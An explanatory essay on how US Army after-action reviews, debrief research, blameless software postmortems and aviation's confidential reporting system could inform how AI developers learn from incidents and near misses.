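# US Army after-action reviews as a model for AI labs learning from incidents

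## How the Army's after-action review works

An after-action review (AAR) is a guided discussion in which the people who took part in an exercise or operation establish what was meant to happen, what happened, why, and what to do differently. The US Army developed it in the 1970s to train combat units, and other armed forces and some businesses have since adopted it. The case for AI developers to adopt it rests on a broader belief from safety engineering that organizations can often foresee and avoid catastrophic accidents if they learn from their near misses. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) applies this belief to AI companies.

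An incident is an event that caused harm or broke a safety limit, and a near miss is one that could have caused harm but did not. AI policy has not settled on a definition of either term. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) found that the OECD and the EU's AI Act define incidents mainly by harm that has already occurred, while the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports, also includes near harm. It found no widely adopted system for tracking near misses in AI, though such systems are standard in mature high-risk industries. The National Institute of Standards and Technology and two US security agencies published voluntary practices for handling incidents during AI training only in October 2026, according to *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026).

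### From the umpire's lecture to the review

Before the 1970s, an Army unit that had fought a mock battle learned the result from an umpire. Umpires judged an assault on a defended position by such things as the attackers' numbers, speed and noise. According to *Foundations of the After Action Review Process* (Morrison and Meliza, 1999), a history published by the Army's behavioral research institute, the senior umpire announced an estimated outcome well after the fighting ended and lectured the unit on its tactics. Soldiers often did not believe the verdict, which rested largely on opinion, and the lecture was often negative enough that they resented it. By the early 1970s, the people who ran and took part in these exercises broadly agreed that the critique hindered the improvement it was meant to produce.

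A better model came from S. L. A. Marshall, a military historian whom the Army had sent to document the Second World War in the Pacific. Unable to reconstruct battles from official records, Marshall began to gather the survivors of an action as soon as it ended and question them as a group, leading them through the fight from start to finish. By the end of the war, Marshall and other Army historians had held more than 2,000 of these interviews in Europe alone. Historians have challenged the evidence for Marshall's best-known claim, that most American riflemen never fired at the enemy, and *After Action Reviews* (Salter and Klein, 2007) notes that critics disparage the interviews for their limited numbers. But the Army took the format from Marshall, a group reconstructing events together without the threat of punishment, and that format does not depend on whether the claim about riflemen is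 true.

The format still required facts to discuss. In 1971 General William Westmoreland, then the Army's chief of staff, directed a board of officers to look for better ways to train units. The board preferred a laser system, but developing and fielding one would take at least 12 years, so it asked the Army Research Institute for a stopgap. The result, in 1973, was SCOPES, a set of infantry exercises in which every soldier wore a number on the helmet and carried a rifle with a six-power telescope. To shoot an opponent, a soldier read the opponent's number through the telescope, fired a blank and called the number to a controller. That controller passed it to a counterpart on the other side, who declared the opponent a casualty. A successor, REALTRAIN, extended the idea to tanks and antitank weapons.

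The institute built the first AARs around these two systems in the mid-1970s. In early trials, soldiers were already gathering unprompted after a mock battle to find out from one another what had happened. The U.S. Army Research Institute later summed up the aim as discussion in an "objective and non-punitive atmosphere."

The National Training Center, the Army's large exercise ground in the California desert, then made the AAR prominent. Force-on-force exercises began there in 1982, when the AAR was already several years old. The center had a highly trained opposing force, instruments that tracked the battle, and expert observer/controllers. These are trainers from outside the unit who watch the exercise, gather data and lead the review. Exercises can last two weeks or more, and *Establishing an Intellectual and Theoretical Foundation for the After Action Review Process* (Bliss, Minnis and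 colleagues, 2011) describes units going through many reviews in that time, from quick informal sessions (hot washes) to formal meetings.

### Why the laser data mattered

The center was also the first place to use the laser equipment that Westmoreland's board had wanted. The Multiple Integrated Laser Engagement System (MILES) puts emitters on weapons and detectors on soldiers and vehicles. It recorded hits and misses more accurately than the telescopes had, needed far fewer controllers, and let soldiers learn the result sooner.

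The larger gain from MILES was that it changed what people argued about. A platoon that an umpire had declared dead could blame the umpire. Once detectors had registered the hits, the platoon had much less room to dispute the count and could discuss how the enemy had got a clear shot. MILES supplied an objective record, meaning evidence of what happened that does not depend on anyone's opinion. Morrison and Meliza treat this as a critical difference between the old critique and the AAR, and their comparison of the two can be summarized as follows.

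| | Umpire's critique | After-action review |
|---|---|---|
| Who speaks | The leader lectures and soldiers listen | Soldiers and leader talk with each other |
| Main topic | Errors | The sequence of events |
| Tone | Defensive | Open to suggestion |
| Source for what happened | Subjective judgment | Objective performance indicators |
| Source for why it happened | Exercise leader and controllers | Participants and the opposing force, as well as leaders and controllers |

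The institute's researchers soon concluded that a review needs evidence of how a unit went about its task, which helps explain its casualties, as well as a count of hits. Some early designers had believed that soldiers could learn all they needed from outcomes. To study how squads crossed dangerous open ground, for instance, the researchers posted a data collector on the far side to note whether the squad could be heard before it could be seen.

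A fuller record did not always make for a better review. Networked tank simulators, which the Army fielded in the 1980s, logged each vehicle's position, speed, gun direction, fuel and ammunition almost continuously, but the first training version had no tools for summarizing the data. A trainer might replay a 15-minute engagement to learn that two of a platoon's four tanks had fired, which a simple table would have shown at a glance. Later software could produce such tables and maps within ten minutes of the end of an exercise.

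Headquarters staffs mostly plan and coordinate, and much of that work happens in people's heads, so instruments can record very little of it. Morrison and Meliza describe a different procedure for these staffs. Each member first rates the group's performance independently, the leader points out where the ratings differ most, and the group talks until it reaches a rating everyone can accept. As a check, the teams that received the group's work can rate its quality and timeliness. Early trials were encouraging, but the procedure's developers wanted more validation before the Army relied on it.

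### Which Army publication applies now

Most writing about the AAR quotes Training Circular 25-20 (1993), which calls the review a professional discussion that lets soldiers "discover for themselves" what happened and why. Newer Army documents are a better starting point for anyone copying the method today. The Army published a *Leader's Guide to After-Action Reviews* in 2013, and the main rules are now in the field manual *FM 7-0, Training* (2021). The manual has a full appendix on AARs and does not list the 1993 circular among its references. The detailed guide is a newer circular, TC 7-0.1, *After Action Reviews*, which the Army announced in *TMD publishes training circular to augment FM and ADP 7-0* (2025) and still listed as the guide in January 2026 in *The Training Management Directorate underneath the Combined Arms Command* (2026). Neither announcement specifies whether TC 7-0.1 formally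 replaces the 1993 circular.

The definition has also changed. The field manual calls an AAR "a guided analysis of an organization's performance" that takes place during and after a training event or an operation. This definition covers real operations, and TC 7-0.1 includes guidance on reviews in combat. The Army still insists that participants work out the lessons for themselves.

### Preparing for a review

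Under the U.S. Army's 2021 manual, the commander plans the review before the exercise starts, deciding who will lead it, who will supply information, which parts of the operation it will cover, who will attend, and when and where it will take place. The plan includes stopping points, such as when a unit reaches a new position, so that soldiers can discuss one phase before they begin the next. Observer/controllers also hold short reviews during breaks in the action. Salter and Klein report that the training centers call these "green book" AARs, after the notebooks the observers carry.

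The manual requires an outside evaluator to know current doctrine and the duties under observation, and to hold at least the same rank as the unit's leader. If a commander has to choose between rank and experience, experience takes priority. For example, a staff sergeant who has served as a tank platoon sergeant makes a better platoon evaluator than a more senior sergeant who has not. The unit's own chain of command, not the evaluator, remains responsible for training the unit.

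During the exercise, the observer writes down events with their times, places and names, and stays out of the way, even wearing camouflage to avoid giving away the unit's position. Afterwards, the observer collects notes from other observers and the opposing force, puts them in chronological order, and picks the few events most relevant to the training objectives. A formal review also calls for a rehearsal. The review site ideally overlooks the ground where the action took place, but a map or terrain model will do if no such site exists.

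### The four questions

Platoons hold their reviews first, for 30 to 45 minutes. Companies follow, for about an hour, and battalions and larger units take about two hours. In a squad or platoon everyone attends, while in larger units the session may include only commanders and other key people. The leader opens by telling participants that anyone with an observation should offer it, that respectful disagreement is welcome, and that no one, whatever their rank, has all the answers.

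The group then takes up the first question, what was supposed to happen. The leader restates the mission, the training objectives and the standard for each task. In a formal review, the opposing force's commander then explains the enemy plan on the same map so everyone can see how the two plans interacted.

To establish what happened, the leader gathers as many viewpoints as possible, down to the individual rifleman. According to the manual, leaders should avoid yes-or-no questions. Instead of asking "Did you see the enemy?", a leader might ask why the unit opened fire as soon as it saw the enemy, which invites soldiers to explain what they knew at that moment and how they weighed it. Open questions are also less likely to put people on the defensive.

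The opposing force's testimony matters most at this stage. L. E. Word, who had served as a senior observer/controller at the National Training Center, urged the Army in the 1980s to bring the opposing force into reviews. Its members know how the unit's moves looked from the other side and what losses the unit inflicted or suffered without realizing it. Including them is not always practical, because after a battalion exercise it is hard to find the particular opponents each platoon faced, and in a simulator the enemy is usually software.

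The third question is what went right or wrong, and why. Salter and Klein consider this harder than the second, because the record of the battle largely establishes what happened, but the unit has to work out the reasons through problem solving. The review leader is not supposed to tell the soldiers which actions were good or bad, though even well-trained observers often do. Participants focus on the failure rather than the person, and when they have to refer to someone, they use the position, such as "the platoon leader," instead of a name. They also discuss successes, since a unit has to know what it does well to keep doing it.

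Last, the group decides how to do the task next time and who is responsible for each change. A common rule of thumb is to spend a quarter of the session on what happened, a quarter on why, and half on what to do about it. The 2021 manual sets no proportions, but the rule helps keep the group from spending the whole session reconstructing what happened.

### A worked example

Morrison and Meliza describe a fictional mock battle fought by an armor company, which is made up of several tank platoons. The second platoon has to cross an open area without covering fire from the first, and the enemy destroys it. A traditional umpire could have blamed the first platoon and moved on to the next error.

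The company starts the review with its plan. The soldiers establish that the plan gave the first platoon an implied task, which was to hold a position from which it could see the enemy and fire if the second platoon came under attack. They then go through the events and find that the first platoon reached that position late. The company can now look for ways to coordinate covering fire with movement and choose one or more to use in future. One option might be a rule that no platoon enters open ground until the covering platoon has radioed that it is in place.

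The story stops there, but in a real review the company could go on to ask why the platoon was late. An objective record would help, such as the one produced by a program the institute developed for the tank simulators, which showed each unit's movement, firing and radio reports on a single timeline. If the timeline showed that the first platoon made many long halts on the way, the company could then ask what caused them.

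### After the session

The leader closes the review by summarizing the main points and linking them to future training, then leaves so the unit can talk privately. Under the U.S. Army's manual, soldiers repeat any task they did not perform to standard, if possible before they leave the exercise. Commanders record the lessons, and higher-level units share theirs with the rest of the Army in a written after-action report.

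Units that train at one of the big centers also receive a take-home package documenting the lessons for use at their own base. In a 1989 study that Morrison and Meliza summarize, leaders of units recently returned from the National Training Center valued the videotapes of their own AARs, which they found specific enough to act on. They said the printed part was too long and offered too few concrete solutions. A later analysis covered packages from 45 companies and 15 infantry battalions that had trained at the Joint Readiness Training Center, the equivalent for light forces. These packages described each unit's strengths and weaknesses in detail but gave every unit much the same training advice, such as holding more force-on-force exercises.

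## What research shows about the review's effects

The Army's early studies did not measure how much the AAR itself contributes to training. In the 1970s, Army researchers found that SCOPES and REALTRAIN taught tactical skills effectively and kept soldiers motivated. But each program combined a more realistic mock battle, an objective record of casualties and a review, and Morrison and Meliza point out that the researchers did not evaluate the review separately. The improvement may therefore have come from the review or from the changes to the mock battle. In two studies of a later tank simulator, which Jones and Mastaglio reported in 2006, small-unit leaders estimated that the AAR accounted for 25 to 35% of the training's benefit.

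Stronger evidence comes from experiments outside the Army, many of them in medicine. The research literature usually calls these reviews debriefs.

### The 2013 meta-analysis

Tannenbaum and Cerasoli's (2013) meta-analysis, *Do Team and Individual Debriefs Enhance Performance?*, statistically pooled the results of earlier studies. Their search returned 1,561 references, of which 31 studies qualified. These contained 46 independent samples, 28 of them from medical settings, and 2,136 units of analysis, which were individuals in some studies and whole teams in others. The average debrief lasted about 18 minutes and the average team had five members, so these debriefs were much shorter and smaller than a battalion's two-hour AAR.

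The analysis included only debriefs that met four conditions. Participants had to work out lessons actively instead of just receiving feedback. The main purpose had to be improvement, with no punishment attached. The discussion had to concern specific events, and the information had to come from more than one source. An AAR that follows Army guidance meets all four conditions. But because the analysis left out punitive reviews, it cannot show how punishment affects a review.

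The average effect size (d) was 0.67. Effect size is the difference between two groups' average results, measured in standard deviations:

d = (average with debriefs − average without debriefs) ÷ standard deviation

Three samples had far larger effects than the rest (2.83, 3.81 and 4.71), and Tannenbaum and Cerasoli found nothing in the samples' methods or subjects to explain why. Without those three, the average effect drops to 0.54 and the effects vary much less, with an estimated 80% of them between 0.35 and 0.73. The lower average is therefore safer to plan around.

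| Type of debrief or study | Samples | Average d | Average d without the three outliers |
|---|---|---|---|
| All debriefs | 46 | 0.67 | 0.54 |
| With a facilitator | 34 | 0.75 | 0.53 |
| Without a facilitator | 2 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Simulated task | 40 | 0.70 | 0.53 |
| Real task | 6 | 0.56 | 0.56 |
| Video or computer playback | 33 | 0.66 | 0.53 |
| No playback | 6 | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| Compared with a group that had no debrief | 17 | 0.72 | 0.52 |
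| Compared only with the same people earlier | 29 | 0.63 | 0.56 |

Facilitated debriefs had three times the effect of unfacilitated ones, which gives some support to the Army's use of observer/controllers. But only two samples lacked a facilitator, and the ratio falls to about two to one when the outliers are removed. Removing them also eliminates the apparent advantage of simulations over real work.

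How researchers measured performance made a larger difference. Studies that used objective measures, such as simulator scores, found an average effect of 0.58, while studies that used people's ratings found 1.07. Raters may be generous when they know someone has just been debriefed. The 0.58 figure is more useful to an organization that wants to know whether its work will improve.

### What "25%" means

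Tannenbaum and Cerasoli summarize their main result as a 25% improvement in performance. This does not mean that a team would score a quarter higher or make a quarter fewer errors, because the figure is calculated differently.

The paper's 25% improvement is a difference in percentile rank. On a normal curve, about 75% of people fall below a point 0.67 standard deviations above the average, so an average performer who gains that much moves from the 50th percentile to about the 75th. The paper's other percentages fit the same arithmetic. An effect of 0.25 moves the average performer to the 60th percentile, listed as a 10% improvement, and an effect of 1.20 moves them to the 88th, listed as 38%. Without the outliers, the main effect moves the average performer to about the 71st percentile.

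An effect of 0.67 standard deviations prevents more errors when performance varies more. Suppose crews average 20 errors per exercise without a debrief. If the standard deviation is three errors, debriefed crews would make two fewer, a 10% reduction. If it is six, they would make four fewer, a 20% reduction. If we picked one debriefed crew and one that wasn't at random, the debriefed crew would do better about 68 times in 100.

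This is still a good result for 18 minutes of discussion, but it is no basis for telling an AI company that AARs will cut its incidents by a quarter.

### Which features help

A larger meta-analysis by Keiser and Arthur (2020) covered 61 studies and found an average effect of 0.79. Muñoz and colleagues (2022) cite this as evidence that the benefit is even larger than the 2013 figure. The two averages may not measure quite the same thing, because the 2013 analysis counted only performance, while Keiser and Arthur also looked at knowledge, attitudes such as satisfaction and confidence, and processes such as communication.

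*After-Action Reviews* (Paul, 2021), a summary for child welfare agencies, describes when reviews worked best. They were especially effective when participants had an objective record of the event, such as a video or documents. Reviews of team performance worked better when the team led the review itself, while reviews of individual performance worked better when an expert in the subject led them. An expert's presence also made the objective record less necessary. Reviews longer than 20 minutes helped individuals more than teams. How tightly the review was structured made no difference.

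Some of this conflicts with the 2013 results. Tannenbaum and Cerasoli found almost no difference between debriefs with and without video or computer playback, and their results tended to favor facilitated debriefs and more structured ones. They suggest that the debriefs in their studies may have been good enough not to need playback. The two analyses also differed in the evidence they compared, because an objective record can be a paper log as well as a video. Keiser reviewed 91 studies in *A systematic review of technology in the after-action review (or debrief)* and found that technology had rarely been the main subject.

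The case for an objective record is therefore reasonable but not settled. It fits the Army's experience that laser data ended arguments about who had been shot. The case for an outside leader is weaker for teams. An AI developer could reasonably let an engineering team run its own routine reviews, as long as the team has the logs available during the review.

In a follow-up meta-analysis, their second, Keiser and Arthur (2022) examined which characteristics of the task and the training increase or reduce the effect. This matters to anyone borrowing the method because an average across resuscitation drills and navigation exercises may not hold for a week-long investigation of a computer system.

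### Reviewing successes as well as failures

Every review leader has to decide whether to spend time on the things that went well. Ellis and Davidi (2005), in *After-Event Reviews*, tested this choice with soldiers who did a series of navigation exercises and had a review after each day of training. One group reviewed both its failures and its successes, while the other reviewed only its failures.

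The soldiers who discussed both successes and failures improved significantly more. Ellis and Davidi also examined the soldiers' mental models, meaning their understanding of what had caused an event and how the causes were connected. At the start, both groups' models of their failures had more ideas, and more links between them, than their models of their successes. This gap closed gradually during the study.

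A likely explanation is that people look for causes when something goes wrong and seldom ask why something went right. A soldier who reaches the right hill may have read the map well or guessed correctly at a fork in the path. Unless someone asks which it was, the soldier may rely on the same guess the next day.

The experiment supports the Army's rule that a unit should discuss what it did well. It also suggests a reason to review near misses, which people can easily mistake for successes because nothing bad happened. However, both groups held reviews, so the comparison shows the value of adding successes to a review, not the value of holding one. Ellis and Davidi call their study a quasi-field experiment, a term for research in a real setting without a laboratory's full control.

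### From better performance to fewer accidents

Much of the research in the 2013 meta-analysis did not assign people to debriefs at random. In 29 of the 46 samples, researchers only compared people with their own earlier performance, and people tend to improve at a task by repeating it. Tannenbaum and Cerasoli note that the 17 samples with a separate comparison group showed much the same effect, which counts against practice as the whole explanation, but they still advise caution about causal conclusions. Only two of the 31 studies were unpublished, so they also don't rule out that studies with disappointing results went unpublished, though they think this is unlikely to have changed the result much.

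It is also unclear how long the gains last. Muñoz and colleagues call research on this question "meager" in *After-Action Reviews and Long-Term Performance*.

These studies measured performance on tasks that people could repeat within days or weeks, such as running a simulated resuscitation. They did not track whether organizations went on to have fewer serious accidents, which is the largest gap for AI developers. A study of accident rates would be very hard to run, because a company that has one serious accident every few years would need decades of data to detect a change. Better performance on everyday tasks may well prevent some accidents, but a rare accident often involves a combination of events that nobody has practiced.

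Research on reviews of real accidents is more relevant to AI labs learning from incidents, but its evidence is much weaker. *Discerning the quality of organizational learning* uses interviews with key participants to compare four post-accident reviews in an elite Israeli combat unit, two successful and two unsuccessful. In the successful cases, the lessons became part of how the unit operated, which depended on winning over its members. Four cases are too few to show how often reviews succeed, but they suggest that a correct finding is of little use if the people who have to act on it are not convinced.

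### When reviews turn into lectures

The experiments tested debriefs that researchers designed or at least watched closely. Everyday AARs are less consistent, even at the Army's own training centers.

In 2006 Salter and Klein studied 40 platoon and company AARs at the Joint Readiness Training Center in Louisiana, 34 of them on videotape, and compared them with the Army's written standard. Some were close to perfect. The observer/controllers generally knew the steps and wanted to help, but many, including some of the most skilled, talked too much and turned the discussion into a lecture.

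Slides prepared in advance were one cause. One leader had planned to discuss handling detainees and began by asking whether the unit had taken any. The soldiers said no, but the leader discussed the topic anyway. Another leader tried to get a unit to adopt a checklist for pre-combat inspections, although the soldiers said they already had their own and followed it.

Leaders also closed off discussion without meaning to. Some put every question to the platoon leader or first sergeant, and after a few minutes the other soldiers stopped contributing. Others answered their own questions when nobody spoke up at once. The reviews went better when the leader began with the most junior soldiers. Drivers and gunners nearly always had something to add, but they had less chance to do so after a senior sergeant had gone through a long list of points.

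One of the better reviews dealt with a weapon that a soldier had fired by accident. The safety catch was off, but the leader continued the discussion beyond that fact, and the group learned that the soldier had very little training on that weapon. The platoon leader decided to make sure that everyone was trained on all of the platoon's weapons.

Salter and Klein did not choose the tapes, and they did not count how many reviews became lectures, partly because a single session could contain both good and bad stretches. Their report shows that the problem was common, but not exactly how common. They describe two earlier studies that give some figures. In one, only 25% of a set of taped platoon and company AARs from the training centers showed high levels of participation. In the other, from 1987, researchers coded everything said in six taped reviews of command group exercises and counted 1,959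 comments and 354 questions. The published summary puts questions at fewer than 18% of utterances, and the counts work out to about 15%. Most of the questions were about a particular action, not the reason for it. Participation was highest where the leader asked the most questions.

Training may explain part of this. New observer/controllers at the center took a three-day course with one 80-minute class on AARs. The class had 74 slides and included a warning not to lecture. No one systematically assessed how well they led reviews afterward, so Salter and Klein drafted a rating scale covering 23 aspects of the job. An AI company that adopts the four questions without teaching people how to ask them would probably get similar results.

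### Whether lessons reached other units

Even after a good AAR, only the participants learn its lessons unless someone passes them on. The Army meant to use its National Training Center both to train units and to identify problems across the whole force. The General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined the results in *Army Training* (1986).

The center trained individual units well. Commanders told the auditors that they had changed how they trained at home. One infantry battalion had taught its soldiers how to breach a barrier without having them do it, and made them practice after its visit. The center's officials said that units returning for another exercise had improved in several areas, including dealing with radio jamming.

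The Army as a whole learned much less. Units in 1985 showed many of the same weaknesses as units in 1981 and 1982. They talked too long on the radio, made poor use of their scouts and failed to coordinate artillery with troop movements. Officials said some problems had become less severe, but the auditors did not have enough data to check. The Army had not combined its observations into one list of recurring problems, and it had no plan for solving them.

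Observers could use data from the center's instruments to help a unit reconstruct its own battle, but the data had too many gaps and errors for comparing many battles over several years. The instruments lost track of vehicles in valleys and trenches and sometimes displayed working vehicles as destroyed, even though the Army had spent more than $42 million running and maintaining them. The Army had also bought the system before deciding what it wanted to learn from it.

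Army analysts successfully tested a way to score units in one type of battle, but then dropped it. Officials gave the auditors different reasons, including a lack of resources. Some speculated that the scores had looked too much like a pass-or-fail test, and said the Army did not want to compare units because commanders might hide known weaknesses. An organization that wants to combine lessons across teams needs comparable data, but collecting it can make the teams less open.

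When the audit came out, the Army was already setting up the Center for Army Lessons Learned to gather and analyze such observations in one place, and GAO later recorded all three of its 1986 recommendations as implemented. But GAO's *Military Readiness* (1999) described the situation as "not fundamentally different." A review by the lessons-learned center had found units repeating many of the same mistakes since 1994. One was failing to coordinate artillery with troop movements, a problem the Army had first recorded at the training center in the early 1980s.

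The 1999 audit helps explain why. The auditors surveyed the commanders of all 123 active-duty battalions that had trained at the three big centers in fiscal year 1998, and 96 replied. Within 90 days of the exercise, 57% of the battalions had lost their operations officer and 21% had lost their commander. Three-quarters of commanders said they could not work on all the weaknesses the exercise revealed. Almost a third found the take-home packages marginally useful or not useful, and one commander's package arrived three months late.

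Repeated mistakes across the Army do not prove that AARs fail, because most of the soldiers who made an error in 1998 had not discussed it in 1994, and many units were arriving less prepared than before. Companies repeat mistakes too. *Learning in the Thick of It*, a management article carried by CBS News, describes an executive who read the review of a failed project that had stumbled twice before and realized the team was "discovering" the same mistakes again.

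In 1995, Army analysts proposed collecting lessons more systematically by putting a team of ten at each training center to gather and organize the data. The plan would have cost about $2 million, while the Army was spending about $1 billion a year on training at the centers. The Army's Training and Doctrine Command decided not to fund it.

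## Blameless postmortems and the conditions for candid reporting

Even a complete computer log of an incident doesn't record what the people involved believed at the time. Reviewers can learn this only if those people are willing to talk. With this in mind, software companies developed the blameless postmortem, a written review of a software failure that looks for causes in the system and does not punish the people involved. The engineer John Allspaw described one version in *Learning from Failure at Etsy*, a 2012 essay for the online marketplace, later reposted on the blog Kitchen Soap. Google describes another in *Postmortem Culture*, a chapter of its book on site reliability engineering, the work of keeping large online services running.

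### What goes into a postmortem

Google's teams decide in advance which events call for a postmortem. Common triggers are an outage that users notice, any data loss, a fault that takes too long to fix, and a monitoring failure. A postmortem may also follow when the on-call engineer has to undo a release or reroute traffic, and anyone with a stake in an event can request one. Etsy's *Blameless problem solving* gives a looser test, which is whether the outcome of a significant incident surprised the staff. Either approach can catch some near misses, such as a bad release that an engineer withdraws before it does damage.

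The people involved then put together a timeline. Allspaw wants engineers to recount what they did and when, what effects they saw, what they expected, what they had assumed, and how they understood the sequence of events as it unfolded. Logs can supply the actions but not the assumptions. Suppose an engineer deletes a live database, thinking it is the test copy, because the two have nearly identical names and the team usually skips the confirmation step. The log shows the deletion, but only the engineer can explain the mix-up, and one who expects a reprimand has a good reason not to mention the skipped step.

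When the group discusses causes, Google's rule is to assume that everyone meant well and acted correctly on the information they had. Allspaw borrows a distinction from the book *Behind Human Error* between the "first story" of a failure, in which human error is the cause, and the "second story," in which the error is an effect of weaknesses deeper in the organization. The first story of the deleted database ends with a careless engineer, while the second continues to the confusing names and the habit of skipping the check, both of which would trip up the next engineer too.

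Allspaw argues that punishment sets off a cycle that makes errors more likely. Engineers who see a colleague punished trust their managers less and stop volunteering details. The managers then know less about how people really do the work, and hidden faults stay in place.

A postmortem ends with a list of action items. At Google, senior engineers review the draft and ask whether the team saved the important data, traced the cause deeply enough and gave the fixes the right priority. Each fix also needs an owner, as in the last of the Army's four questions, because a team can easily file the list and forget it.

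After the review, Google shares the postmortem as widely within the company as is useful, usually with the larger engineering team or a mailing list. It also stores the postmortem in a searchable collection. A monthly newsletter features a well-written postmortem, and some teams hold reading clubs. New engineers may play the "Wheel of Misfortune," re-enacting an old incident with the original incident commander present.

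### How it differs from an AAR

The Army holds an AAR after every exercise, including those that went well, whereas a postmortem follows a failure. A company that relies only on postmortems will therefore seldom study its successes, which Ellis and Davidi found worth reviewing. Its staff also get less practice at speaking openly about mistakes. A platoon at a training center may hold many reviews in two weeks, so admitting a mistake becomes routine, but an engineer may go months without a postmortem and then have to be candid right after a serious failure.

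A postmortem's advantage over an AAR is that it leaves a document. An AAR is mainly a conversation, and the Army has struggled for decades to pass the lessons on to units that were not there. Google's engineers can look up an incident years later, and the company has added standard data fields to its postmortem template so that it can search for problems that recur across products. But managers, lawyers and courts can also read a written record, which gives the people writing it more reason to be careful about what they admit.

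The evidence for postmortems is weaker than for AARs. The experiments on debriefs tested short discussions, so their results do not directly apply to a written investigation. Google credits its postmortem culture with reducing outages but gives no supporting figures in the chapter.

### Careless and malicious people

One objection is that a company that promises never to punish anyone also protects people who are careless and the few who mean harm.

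Allspaw responds to the criticism that blameless reviews let people "off the hook." Engineers at Etsy are still responsible for explaining what they did and helping to prevent a repeat, and Allspaw finds that most are glad to do it. This answers the criticism well for engineers who made an honest mistake, but not for those who ignored a known danger or sabotaged the system.

The usual reply is that an organization can have a just culture, which protects people who report honest errors but still disciplines recklessness and deliberate harm. It is hard to decide where to draw the line. Allspaw quotes the safety researcher Erik Hollnagel's view that accidents happen because people believe one of three things: that the accident is impossible, that it has no connection with what they are doing, or that the likely gain is well worth the risk. The third belief lies behind many sensible decisions,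 but also behind reckless driving. In his essay, Allspaw leaves the boundary largely to the people who do the work, arguing that managers cannot set it well by themselves.

Aviation regulators have been more specific. In *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021), the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) offers leniency only for violations that were "inadvertent and not deliberate," and it excludes crimes, accidents and cases that reveal a lack of competence. Pilots can read these terms before anything goes wrong. An AI company could also publish its exceptions in advance, and it could give disciplinary cases to someone other than the person who leads the review. Otherwise employees have to guess whether an honest account will later be used against them.

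### Separation from career decisions

The main meta-analysis of debriefs left out punitive reviews, so the closest evidence on career consequences comes from research on job appraisals. In *Where all the Children are Above Average*, Jawahar and Williams (1998) pooled 22 studies in which researchers varied the purpose of a performance rating. Some raters understood that their ratings would affect decisions such as pay or promotion, while others rated for research or staff development.

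Ratings with career consequences were higher than ratings without them by about a third of a standard deviation (d = 0.32). The difference was 0.41 in real workplaces but only 0.09 in laboratories. It was also larger when managers rated their subordinates (0.40) than when subordinates rated their managers (0.09). Results varied widely across studies, and some comparisons rest on few studies, but the pattern fits the explanation that people shade their judgments most when they have to live with the consequences.

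The research measured how generously people rate others, but reviews also depend on how openly people admit their own mistakes. Colleagues who know that a promotion committee will read a postmortem may judge a friend's bad decision too leniently. The Army's procedure for headquarters staffs, in which members rate the group's performance, could also produce inflated ratings.

Google does not completely separate the two, since it recommends rewarding good postmortems through performance management. At a company-wide meeting in 2014, an engineer described a release that had taken down a critical service for four minutes. The engineer had tested it thoroughly and reversed it at once, and received two bonuses from colleagues and a round of applause. Rewarding openness is safer than punishing error, but this incident also reflected well on the engineer. Someone who had skipped the tests and taken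 an hour to notice the outage would need more courage to report it.

### A receiver who cannot punish

In December 1974 a TWA airliner approaching Washington's Dulles Airport descended too early and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had misunderstood a clearance from air traffic control. Six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake at the same place and narrowly missed the mountain. NASA's *ASRS*, a history of the reporting system that followed, recounts that the United pilots reported the incident to their company's new internal program. The program warned other United pilots, but no system existed to warn pilots at other airlines.

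The FAA set up a national reporting program in 1975. Linda Connell, who later directed its successor, told the pilots' association AOPA in *Safety through confidentiality* that the program received no reports in six months. The FAA can fine pilots and suspend their licenses, and the pilots' union said that the same agency could not also receive their reports. So the FAA asked NASA, which has no power over pilots, to run the system. The Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) opened in April 1976 and had received more than 2.3 million reports by April 2026, according to NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026).

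NASA protects reporters partly by returning the strip of the form that identifies them, which it stamps as a receipt and does not copy. Staff then remove other identifying details, so many reports describe events at a fictional "Airport ZZZ." However, NASA passes reports of crimes and accidents to the authorities with the names attached.

The other part is a limited immunity. The FAA promises not to request the reports or use them for enforcement, again except for crimes and accidents. If it learns of a violation in some other way, it can still investigate and record the violation, but it will not fine the pilot or suspend the pilot's license as long as:

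- the violation was inadvertent and did not involve a crime, an accident or a lack of competence;
- the FAA has not found the pilot in violation during the previous five years; and
- the pilot proves that they sent NASA a report within ten days of the violation, or of when they learned or should have learned of it.

These rules favor reports of near misses, because a pilot can report a near collision with another aircraft in confidence but not an actual collision. Pilots also have motives for reporting other than immunity, since about 42% of reports have nothing to do with broken rules, according to AOPA.

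The contrast between no reports and 2.3 million does not show how much the receiver mattered. Connell also credits an FAA official who insisted on strong immunity incentives, and pilots' representatives helped shape the new system. Nor does the number of reports measure safety, because NASA acknowledges that voluntary reports are not a representative sample of events. A rise in reports may reflect more danger or more trust.

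NASA's history also warns that when a company runs its own program, fear of liability can distort it, managers may suppress findings that make the company look bad, and competitors never learn from the findings. An AI developer's internal postmortems have all three weaknesses, even if they are blameless.

### Legal exposure

An employer's promise not to punish its staff does not bind prosecutors. US wildland firefighters faced this problem after the Thirtymile fire, which killed four Forest Service firefighters in Washington State in July 2001. Congress afterwards required the Agriculture Department's inspector general to investigate such deaths, and in January 2007 federal authorities charged the crew's boss, Ellreese Daniels, with 11 felonies, four for involuntary manslaughter and seven for lying to investigators. In 2008 Daniels pleaded guilty to two reduced counts of making false statements.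 He received three years of probation and 90 days of work release, according to Wildfire Today.

Within weeks of the charges, the International Association of Wildland Fire surveyed firefighters about them. Of 3,362 full-time wildland firefighters, 36% said they would make themselves less available for fire assignments, according to FireRescue1's *Survey*. Flathead Beacon's *Fire Bosses Face Personal, Legal Liability* (2008) reports that 23% would refuse to serve as incident commander, the person in charge of fighting a fire.

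The survey, taken while the news was fresh, recorded what people said they would do. Forest Service officials replied that classes for new incident commanders were still filling up, according to a news story that the policy institute IATP reposted. The questions were also about taking assignments, not about speaking openly afterwards. Candor may also have suffered. The only charges that led to a conviction were about what Daniels had told investigators, and a cautious firefighter could conclude that it was safest to tell them nothing.

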